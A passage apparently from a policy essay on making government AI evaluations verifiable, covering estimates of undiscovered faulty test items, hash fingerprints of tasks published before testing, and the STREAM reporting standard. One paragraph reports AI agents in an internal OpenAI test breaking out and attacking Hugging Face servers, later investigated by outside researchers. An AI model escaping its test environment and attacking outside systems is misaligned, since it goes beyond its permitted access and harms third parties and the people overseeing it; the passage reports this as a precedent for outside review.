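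Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 faulty questions, the second finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If the second also found two thirds of all the faults, the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 14 faults, so about one is still undiscovered. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for anybody to see. The tester could publish all these numbers without revealing any part of the questions.

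Outsiders have a recent precedent for reading sensitive material and publishing what they learned, though it involves a company. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI broke out and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, where CAISI had downloaded DeepSeek's model. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Protect Democracy recounts that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and published their analysis within about six weeks of the incident. The complaint contrasts this with the government's framework, since nobody outside can tell whether it tests for that kind of behaviour.

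#### Fingerprints

A fingerprint would address one of the complaints about CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, that readers had to take its word that it had fixed the suite in advance. The tester combines each task *S* with its own long random number *r* and calculates

*c* = *H*(*r*, *S*)

where *H* is a standard hash function, of the kind used to check software in an enclave. The tester publishes the list of fingerprints before it tests anything. Nobody can work back from *c* to the task, and the random number stops people from confirming a guess. If the tester later shows a task and its random number to a reviewer, the reviewer can recalculate *c* and confirm that the task was in the original suite.

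Publishing a fingerprint of each task before testing would help readers detect changes made to the suite after the tester saw the results. Suppose two models each solve 50 of 100 tasks. The tester then drops ten tasks that only the second model solved, perhaps because someone thinks they look faulty. Of the remaining 90 tasks, the first model has solved 50, or 56%, and the second has solved 40, or 44%. With 100 fingerprints on record, readers would see that ten tasks were missing and could ask why.

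A fingerprint can't show that the tasks were fair or correct. It works best together with review by outside experts, because a public lottery draw could then pick the random sample of numbered tasks that they see. Fingerprinting takes almost no money or effort, yet no state tester seems to have tried it.

#### Reporting standards

Under STREAM, a report should state what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results affected decisions. STREAM was written for developers' reports, but most of it would also suit government reports. For example, it might have prompted UK AISI to give the success rates missing from its study of novices writing protocols. The international network's guide already calls for evaluators to record their settings and versions, so the institutes must have much of this information.

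Outsiders can't use a reporting standard to detect false statements or to overturn an order not to publish. If CAISI met every STREAM requirement for its tests of closed American models but the reports stayed inside the government, outsiders would be no better informed.
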